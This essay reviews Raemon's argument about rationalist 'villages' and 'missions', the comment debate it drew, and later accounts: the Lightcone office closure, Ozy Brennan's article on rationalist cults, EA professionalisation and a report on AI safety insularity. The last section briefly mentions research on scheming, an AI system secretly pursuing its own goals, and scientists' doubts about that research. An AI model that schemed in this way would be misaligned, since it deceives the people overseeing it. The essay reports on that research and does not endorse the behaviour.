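The longest argument in the thread began with a comment by Viliam about how groups choose their members. He thought that some people damage any community they join, and that religious groups quietly keep them at a distance by asking for work. For example, people who only like to talk about helping the poor don't turn up to cook the soup, so the cooks can meet separately and get to know each other. He thought that organising online made this harder, since people who dislike an idea argue with it instead of staying at home. His examples were the Dragon Army house and the Secular Solstice. He wrote that some readers had once treated singing together as a threat to their rationality, but that the Solstice was now perfectly normal.

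A participant in the original debate replied that Viliam was caricaturing the critics, and that the Solstice seemed normal only because the people who objected to it had left, or had stopped coming and saw no point in arguing again. Rationalists call this evaporative cooling. As dissenters leave, the average opinion of those who remain moves further from theirs.

Raemon endorsed the comment. He thought the Solstice had deserved to win, but confirmed that some unhappy people had left and that others had stayed, quietly annoyed. He also knew of people who had been worried at first, attended, and decided after a couple of years that it was fine. He could name fewer than ten people in either group and was reluctant to generalise. The critic pointed out that this count was biased, because Raemon was less likely to meet people who still disliked the Solstice. The critic then asked whether anyone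 had gone from liking it to thinking it was bad. Raemon had not heard of anyone.

Viliam looked through the old discussion and couldn't find the terrible comments he remembered. He conceded that anything a community does will look obviously right afterwards if it causes the opponents to leave, but he still found it odd that anyone would leave over a song. Another commenter thought the song was only a small part of it. In this commenter's view, LessWrong had begun as a place for serious scientists and readers of hard science fiction, and many of the early members disliked it becoming softer and more like a fan community.

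The organisers' own records would not have solved the problem. The *Feedback* form for the 2014 New York Solstice was written for attendees, who were asked to rate how glad they were to have gone on a scale from 1 to 5. Organisers could use the answers to improve the next year's songs, but not to count the people who stayed away because there would be songs. The critics also had some reason to worry, since Raemon (2017) had himself conceded in *Rational Ritual* that careless ritual can reinforce beliefs.

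Constantin had proposed judging a community institution by whether it is good for its members, but any rule about who belongs also changes who is there to ask. If a village's members are asked to sacrifice more and then report being happier, the sacrifice may have brought them closer or driven out the unhappy ones. To find out which, someone has to ask the people who left.

### The missing rules for bad actors

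Raemon's list of what a good village needs includes a way of dealing with bad actors. A commenter asked him to be more concrete about this and about where to draw boundaries. The commenter acknowledged that the subject was hard to discuss openly, but thought that doing so would benefit a community trying to share norms. Raemon replied that he had only very preliminary thoughts. He hoped to write about the subject soon but could not promise to, because it was fraught and a bad attempt could do damage.

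His caution is understandable, but it leaves a large gap in the plan. The filters people proposed in the thread would mainly keep out the lazy. One commenter had heard of people who came to the community to get free work out of idealistic members, and suggested giving volunteers' contact details only to those who could show what they had already done. Viliam's soup kitchen works similarly. Neither would stop someone who works hard and is well liked but mistreats people. Such a person would pass every test of commitment Raemon described and might well end up running the events.

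### Four other models

Raemon worried that he had focused everyone on the village, so he posted some alternatives. One was to do without a community and treat good reasoning as a professional skill. He found this insufficient because the skill alone does not lead people to work on the world's hardest problems. An employer can supply that purpose and work hard on its internal community, as Google does, but Raemon doubted that it would bring soup to a sick employee. A commenter added that Google will probably put its own interests first whenever they conflict with an employee's, for instance if the employee wants to refuse overtime.

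The thread contains four more detailed models. Raemon described the university, which was Habryka's idea, and the church. A commenter who ran a weekly meditation group at REACH suggested the sangha, a Buddhist community of committed practitioners. Raemon still considered the fourth model, the archipelago, ideal.

| Model | Who gets in | What it asks of them | What they receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
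| University | People who pay, or who apply and meet a standard | A few years studying what the mission needs, after which they move on | Training, clubs and preparation for a career |
| Church | Anyone who accepts the minimum duties | A tenth of their income and regular attendance | Help in illness or grief, and activities to join |
| Sangha | People committed to the practice; others tend to drift away | A commitment that affects the rest of their lives | The company of others with the same commitment |
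| Archipelago | Each group decides for itself | That group's standards | A group that suits them, and the chance to belong to several |

The university has the clearest boundary. People know whether they have been admitted, and nobody feels like a failure for leaving after a few years, because everyone does. But this also means it cannot be a lasting home, and it has no obvious place for members who are raising children or who finished the course long ago and want to stay near friends.

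A church handles large numbers of people better than the other models. Hundreds of strangers can sit through a service without spoiling it, and anyone who wants to be more involved can look at the notice board and join the choir. Raemon admitted that he had never attended a church for long and was partly guessing. One commenter admired a church's second, inner boundary between clergy and ordinary members. A church can admit members with all sorts of opinions because those members don't give the sermons. That protects the group from people who come only to stir up controversy, but it also makes the clergy's mistakes harder to correct, which is a serious drawback for a community built on truthseeking.

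Raemon had seen secular versions of churches fail, and the blogger Scott Alexander likewise recalls in *Clarification On "Fake Tradition Is Traditional"* that most of those started in the 2010s fell apart. A reader who had grown up as a Seventh-day Adventist liked that church members who move can find a congregation almost anywhere. Raemon thought that local rationalist meetups already did some of this, but that the most capable members still felt pressure to move to the main hubs.

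The commenter who proposed the sangha thought the mission could filter people without anyone having to enforce a boundary, because those who cared deeply would stay and the rest would find other interests. The village could therefore remain open. The commenter thought its real problem was neglect, and compared it to a shanty town around a small fort.

Raemon recognised his own experience in this but pointed out that commitment was not enough. He wanted to see a certain level of initiative and competence before he would regularly invite someone into mission spaces, and he thought others felt the same. Some people wanted to help and were good at some things but not others, and the community pushed them away, not always subtly. The commenter thought this was proper in a sangha but conceded that it might work against a mission that needs to train people. This weakens the comparison considerably,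 because a sangha tests people's commitment, while Berkeley also tested their ability, and devoted people could fall short there however hard they tried.

In an archipelago, one group can be demanding and another gentle, so the community doesn't have to choose one answer. Raemon thought its weakness was a shortage of leaders, since each group needs someone who can uphold and teach its standards and make the group worth the trouble. His own plan, as far as he had one, was to improve the mission community, with moderately high fences. In the village he would advise others and help them organise, but he had made it a rule not to be directly responsible for anything. This was probably sensible for someone with his skills and position, but he was one of the community's most experienced organisers, and by his own account the village kept running short of people because others made the same choice.

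### Raemon's second thoughts

Raemon had put off writing the essay for a year. A couple of people who read a draft warned that naming the village and the mission might make people's thinking rigid or divide them into factions, and so cause more trouble than it solved. While revising, he also noticed that he had no clear principle to teach and no particular action to ask for. For a few hours he thought he would leave the essay unpublished.

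Raemon changed his mind because he believed the two words described what was already happening, whether or not they described what should happen. He had also just had several conversations in which he first had to summarise the whole argument. The thread contains little sign of factions. Commenters mostly used the terms to make finer distinctions, such as between a village and a mission community. One doubted that there was a single mission, since people came to rationality for AI, self-improvement, the pleasure of clever ideas or company. Raemon answered that he had deliberately defined it broadly, to include anyone trying to change the world who thinks clearly and cooperates with others. That definition is less divisive but also makes the mission less specific, and he had credited much of the village's energy to how specific its origins were.

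Raemon had trouble with the double meaning of "village" and, in a comment on *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission*, asked readers to suggest separate terms. He reasoned that a structure for 150 or more people has to work differently from one for 30 to 50, whatever its priorities. He had chosen the word partly because Berkeley was literally the size of a village, and he advised most rationalists in nearby Oakland to move there.

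A commenter who had moved from Seattle to the Bay Area said Seattle had felt two or three times more like a village, because the community was small enough for everyone to gather at one main group house. The comparison is not quite fair to Berkeley, since the commenter had lived in Oakland and San Francisco but never there. Still, it suggests that Raemon's two senses of "village", a large settlement and a place that puts its people first, can conflict, and that adding people to Berkeley could make it feel less like a village.

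## What later accounts of the community add

In 2019 Raemon drew mostly on his own experience. Since then his team has opened and closed a large shared office in Berkeley and published its reasons. People who lived through some badly run rationalist groups have described them to an interviewer, and a few writers have used his essay directly.

### Posts that cite the essay

GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists nine posts and five comments that link to *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission*, the latest from March 2024. These links are weak evidence of influence, since people often link to an essay only to explain a word.

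Raemon's *My "2.9 trauma limit"* (2023) is the later account closest to the essay's subject. A few months into the pandemic, he was waking up in tears about once a week. He started counting his traumas, half seriously, and guessed that three would break him. Afterwards he had to work out what community should mean, because many of his earlier thoughts about it now seemed incoherent. Part of him wanted to be a "humble village priest" who helped the people around him, but he also felt that the village was not safe and that he could not in good conscience stay there and enjoy a nice life while the wider world needed protecting. Five days after he told Habryka that he had reached 2.9, a minor argument about software pushed him over the limit.

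The essay ranked the mission above the village, and four years later Raemon found that ranking painful to live by. He left out the private details, so readers cannot tell how much of his distress came from the conflict between the two. He says it helped to keep his job, which he did because he had seen other people start processing their emotions and never stop. Two small winter solstice gatherings, a village custom, also helped him cope with the mission by giving him a place to work through his feelings about existential risk.

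*University groups as impact-driven truth-seeking teams* (2024) proposes that effective altruist student groups stop presenting ready-made causes and work like small research teams, with everyone trying to find out how to do the most good. It says a demanding introductory course might put off students who dislike mathematics, economics or philosophy, and leaves open whether this would be "a good fence" or would lose people who could have contributed. The group would be selecting people for a task, so this fence is closer to the standards Raemon set for the mission than to the fence he wanted for the village.

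*Illegible impact is still impact* (2020) argues that contributions count even when they are hard to measure. Its writer knew people who were stuck in a self-reinforcing spiral that kept them from doing much good, and who escaped through luck or friends' help. This fits Raemon's view that a village helps the mission, but the evidence is the writer's recollection of a few unnamed people. None of the three posts describes anyone building a village according to Raemon's plan.

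### The Lightcone office

The LessWrong team became Lightcone Infrastructure, which opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism or rationality. About a year and a half later, it announced that the office would close on 24 March 2023. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) reproduces the messages its authors sent to explain the decision to the people who worked there.

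A hundred or more people had more or less permanent access, and three organisations used the office as their main base. Counting guests and partygoers, Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people had used it. Rent cost $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000. With staff time, the total was roughly $1.4 million a year. Habryka thought the rent was about one and a half times what was necessary, because the team had started quickly in a flexible WeWork space and then put off signing a long lease. Even allowing for that, the office's rent was far higher than that of REACH, which was open to almost anyone and had struggled to pay $6,000 a month, about a twelfth as much. The office did far more for its regulars, but the gap fits the earlier pattern in funding.

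Habryka's main reason for closing was doubt about the surrounding organisations, and had little to do with how well the office ran. He had assumed that these organisations were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so that helping them grow would do good. He had begun to doubt this before FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed, and the collapse made him doubt it much more. He thought FTX's dishonesty was not far from normal for the wider network. He also thought that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably brought the danger closer. He now thought his work was likely enough to be harming the world that he could not justify continuing.

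Raemon conceded in passing that the village would be weaker if the mission were fake. The office's closure shows one way this can happen. It closed after its hosts lost confidence in the mission's institutions, and a hundred people lost their daily meeting place, whether or not they shared that doubt. Pace interviewed 16 of them about how the closure would affect them. He learned of new benefits the office had provided and became more hopeful about building something similar in future.

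Some of Habryka's other complaints were about belonging. In a message from October 2022, before FTX collapsed, he wrote that many people in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, found it hard to think clearly in the social environment at the time. Several had told him that they thought better away from Berkeley, though he did not know whether their work showed this. He was anxious about being left out of some inner circle, despite being one of the best-connected people there. He had also felt strong pressure to keep out interesting people who were slightly awkward, had given in to it, and thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

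The office therefore restricted who could join, but not in a way Habryka liked. Pace said the team invited people whose work it respected, and also people in good standing with the wider network, such as those with major funding or a widely read publication. Over the last year the second criterion had dominated his choices. He thought it increasingly let in people who had come for "an interesting, well-paying job" among nice nerds. One person he interviewed often could not tell whether a newcomer was interested in the research or in how the rewards worked. Admission to the office had come to depend mainly on the single status ladder that Raemon had worried about.

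Pace's other observation is harder to fit with the case for keeping work and home apart. He had hoped that people at the office would help each other grow, but with a few exceptions they did not. Few new collaborations began there except between people who already had a long history, and nobody made up songs or stories about the office. He thought this was partly because an office leaves out other parts of people's lives, such as socialising. If he is right, people who share only a workplace may not help each other much.

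All this evidence comes from two people explaining their own decision. They tracked who came to the office but not whether it improved anyone's research or left anyone lonelier, and they had no similar office to compare it with. Habryka himself suspected that some of his gloom was ordinary unhappiness at his social world becoming more professional. Nobody lived at the office, so we cannot conclude from its closure what happens when people live where they work. The account is much better evidence about fences and dependence, because the hosts were describing their own choices and criticising their own work.

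Lightcone's next shared space after the office was Lighthaven. When a reader asked in early 2025 how the two differed, a team member replied that Lighthaven charges for most things, which makes people less inclined to flatter their hosts. Lighthaven mainly hosts events, many of them for people from neighbouring communities, and only 10 to 20 people work there permanently. The team had decided to support fewer people over the long term and let many more visit.

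### When one group provides everything

Some smaller organisations show what can happen when people depend on the same group for work, housing and friendship, which the office could not show. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan's article in the magazine *Asterisk*, investigates several groups on the edges of the rationalist community that went badly wrong. Brennan spoke to ten people who had been associated with such groups, and to others who remembered the community's early years. The Zizians have been linked to six violent deaths. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader had great power over its members. Leverage Research studied psychology, among other things, and some of its teams ended up fighting each other with occult rituals.

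Brennan is a rationalist, and the people interviewed included former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. Brennan disclosed this and argued that these ties brought unusual access and honesty from people who are often hostile to outsiders. That is plausible, since former members had reason to distrust a stranger. But the ties also mean that someone with friends in the community was judging its health.

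Leverage is the clearest case of mixing home, work and cause. Its researchers lived together, at first to save money, and mostly dated and socialised with each other. Leverage provided meals and transport and handled their mail. It also ran long sessions in which members examined their own minds, and it looked after people when the sessions set off a crisis. This support looked kind, and some of it probably was, but many people came to rely on the group for nearly everything they needed, and some found themselves helpless after leaving.

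Leverage was also reluctant to fire people. If someone did not fit in one team, it moved them to another, so it kept people whom its methods were harming and people who were harming others. Constantin had predicted something close to this for an organisation that tries to be both a home and a project, but she had worried mainly about the quality of the work, and at Leverage the members suffered too.

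Brennan did not think living together was the main cause, however. Most of the people interviewed insisted that the beliefs came first. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, meaning that they act on whatever an argument implies, and people who are willing to break with convention. Both habits have helped them at times, as when many took Covid-19 seriously early. But acting on a theory of human psychology can do harm if the theory is wrong. At Leverage, "demons" began as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and over time many researchers came to believe the occult was a real force.

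Brennan also blames the promise in Yudkowsky's early essays that better thinking could make a person brilliant and help them save the world. The promise appeals most to people with serious problems, and those who are ill, unemployed or short of money in an expensive city find it hardest to leave a bad group. Some also believe that AI may soon kill everyone and that they lack the skills to help. They may join any project that offers them a role, or spend ten hours at a time discussing their own failings in the hope of becoming useful. Brennan's interviews suggest what can happen to people who lack the way out of the mission that Raemon had wanted newcomers to have.

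One comparison in the article suggests that home and mission need not always be kept separate. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also combined the two. Mike Blume arrived there depressed and unemployed, and got himself out of bed by thinking that the future depended on it. The community helped him learn useful skills and become more stable. He now works as a programmer and gives to charities, including some that work on AI safety. People from Benton House and similar groups remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job, playing games and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok, while people from the worst groups remembered endless tense conversations about each other's motives.

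Brennan concluded that groups tend to do well when they have tasks whose success they can check against the outside world, and badly when they spend their time analysing themselves. Even within Leverage, the teams with practical goals, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, were healthier. This explanation is more specific than "mixing home and work is dangerous", and it would explain Benton House. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who are coping may find practical work more easily, and a group already in trouble may spend more time discussing itself.

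Brennan nevertheless advised people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, to have friends outside the community, and to be cautious about joining a demanding group if they have nowhere else to go. That last point is a practical answer to the commenter who had worried about a village and an income both depending on the mission. Brennan also asked rationalists not to treat people as uncool because they cannot get a job in AI safety, much as Raemon had requested a second status ladder. Another request was to stay in touch with friends in troubled groups. Leverage's members had found parties awkward because they had to keep defending their employer, so they went to fewer and became more isolated.

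Brennan judged the wider community "remarkably functional", with much more mutual support and many more summer barbecues than cults. The interviews can't establish this, since Brennan chose most of the groups because something had gone wrong in them, and did not count how many rationalists had ever joined one or compare them with other subcultures. One person interviewed suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else and that their disasters just make better stories. That may be right, but readers can't tell from the article. Brennan also acknowledged that the article's account of the Zizians is speculative, because the group has no former members who could describe it. The interviews are most useful for showing how a group can trap people step by step, even when no single person set out to do it.

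### How much mission people want in their lives

Rationalists had argued about similar dangers in 2021, after a former member published an account of MIRI and CFAR. In the discussion, one commenter recommended that rationalists stop letting rationality take over their whole lives, for example by donating to other causes, keeping ordinary holidays, and holding parties less focused on learning and building theories.

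Someone who had worked at MIRI and lived in the Bay Area for eight years replied that they would love to go to the parties this commenter was complaining about. They had no close rationalist friend they talked to even once a week. At parties they found too much small talk and too little discussion of existential risk, and felt they were reading from a script. With friends outside the community, they had to hide most of what mattered to them or spend the evening explaining it. They accepted that the advice would suit some people but thought it would be an overcorrection for most.

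The exchange complicates Raemon's picture of a village where people can relax away from the mission, because this person relaxed by talking about the mission. One set of customs would not have suited both of them, which favours his archipelago of smaller groups, provided somebody is willing to run them.

### A professional field or a community

By 2026 the mission had much more money and many more jobs than when Raemon wrote. Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has had friends among the rationalists for nearly twenty years without joining them, recalls in *EA Safety* (2026) that the community began around the same time as his blog, and that he and the rationalists used to regard each other as harmless. He now takes them seriously because their institutions have become powerful enough to shape the future of AI.

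Effective altruists were meanwhile debating whether people working on AI safety still needed a community. In a 2026 post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, wrote that the fall of FTX had accelerated two trends: the movement had become more professional, and most of its leading organisations had come to regard AI as the most important problem. These organisations could now hire an accountant without asking for a pledge to charity, a vegan diet or an interest in strange philosophy. Reardon preferred the older style but presented the case for the newer one fairly. According to that case, large projects need people who see the world differently, and those people have to feel respected. A field with ordinary offices and salaries can recruit them, but a movement will stay small if it waits for everyone to adopt its philosophy.

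Reardon argued for community because hiring people for well-defined jobs does not produce people who can tell their leaders they are wrong. The people he admired most had started by asking how to do good, argued about it with others, and worked out their own view of the world. He wanted groups where this could happen again, and said he would judge them partly by whether the objections he heard impressed him, and not by how many members took jobs at approved organisations. This resembles Raemon's wish for a village that does not exist to recruit. However, Reardon had an interest in the conclusion, because he was launching a project to revive such groups and looking for a co-founder.

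A commenter who does not work on AI explained why this might be difficult. They wrote that an effective altruist working on global health now gains less from the movement's conferences, professionally and socially, than a few years ago, and might do better at a global health conference. Their values had not changed, but they no longer felt the community helped them act on them. They first wrote that funding for other causes had dried up, then conceded that this was overstated after another reader listed large increases, including an extra $175 million for GiveWell's work. They still found fewer grants for individuals like them. Funding for a cause does not give people a reason to meet, so when a community's shared purpose narrows, members who work on something else can lose their place in it even if nobody excludes them.

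The same commenter described four kinds of in-person group: a professional society; a moral community like the Unitarian Universalists, a liberal religious movement that requires no creed; a group like a debating team, whose members share an interest and tend to like each other; and a group like a hiking club, whose members share only an activity. The commenter thought a professional society made less and less sense for a mixed membership, and preferred the moral community and the debating team. Reardon agreed, and one of his first ideas for an event was a reading followed by a sermon or a debate. The moral community comes closest to Raemon's church, and the commenter expected many effective altruists, themselves included, to roll their eyes at it.

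Organisers also have trouble proving that such groups are worth paying for. *Running a professional engine on hobbyist fuel* argues that belonging keeps people involved long enough to take the next step, and that trust makes them willing to change their lives after a conversation. A member of the community asked how anyone could measure this, and compared an organiser to a janitor, whose work people notice when it stops. The writer thought the question was fair but had no answer. Funders had turned REACH down partly for lack of a clear measure of success, and organisers evidently still don't have one.

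Professional work has not separated people's careers from their private lives, either. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 report in the AI publication Transformer, describes researchers, funders and company employees who are concentrated in London and the Bay Area and are often friends, housemates or partners. Transformer noted that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The report warns that in such a small circle people can mistake agreement for truth, and a few ideas can dominate research. It cites scientists who compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with ape language research from fifty years ago, when investigators who wanted a result read too much into what they saw.

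The people Transformer interviewed also explained why they work this way. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been hiring, said it was much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research group Apollo, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the forefront of AI is like three years anywhere else. Most sources thought people generally handled their conflicts of interest in good faith. Transformer's report gives examples of close ties and of critics who distrust the results, but it does not show that researchers with more friends in the field make more mistakes.

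Transformer pointed out that academics also marry each other. But university researchers usually have to persuade reviewers from outside their circle, while much AI safety work first appears on LessWrong or as an unreviewed paper. Outside review would let AI safety researchers keep their friends and still have strangers check their work. It would be less help to a researcher who has begun to doubt the whole programme and whose housemates all work on it.
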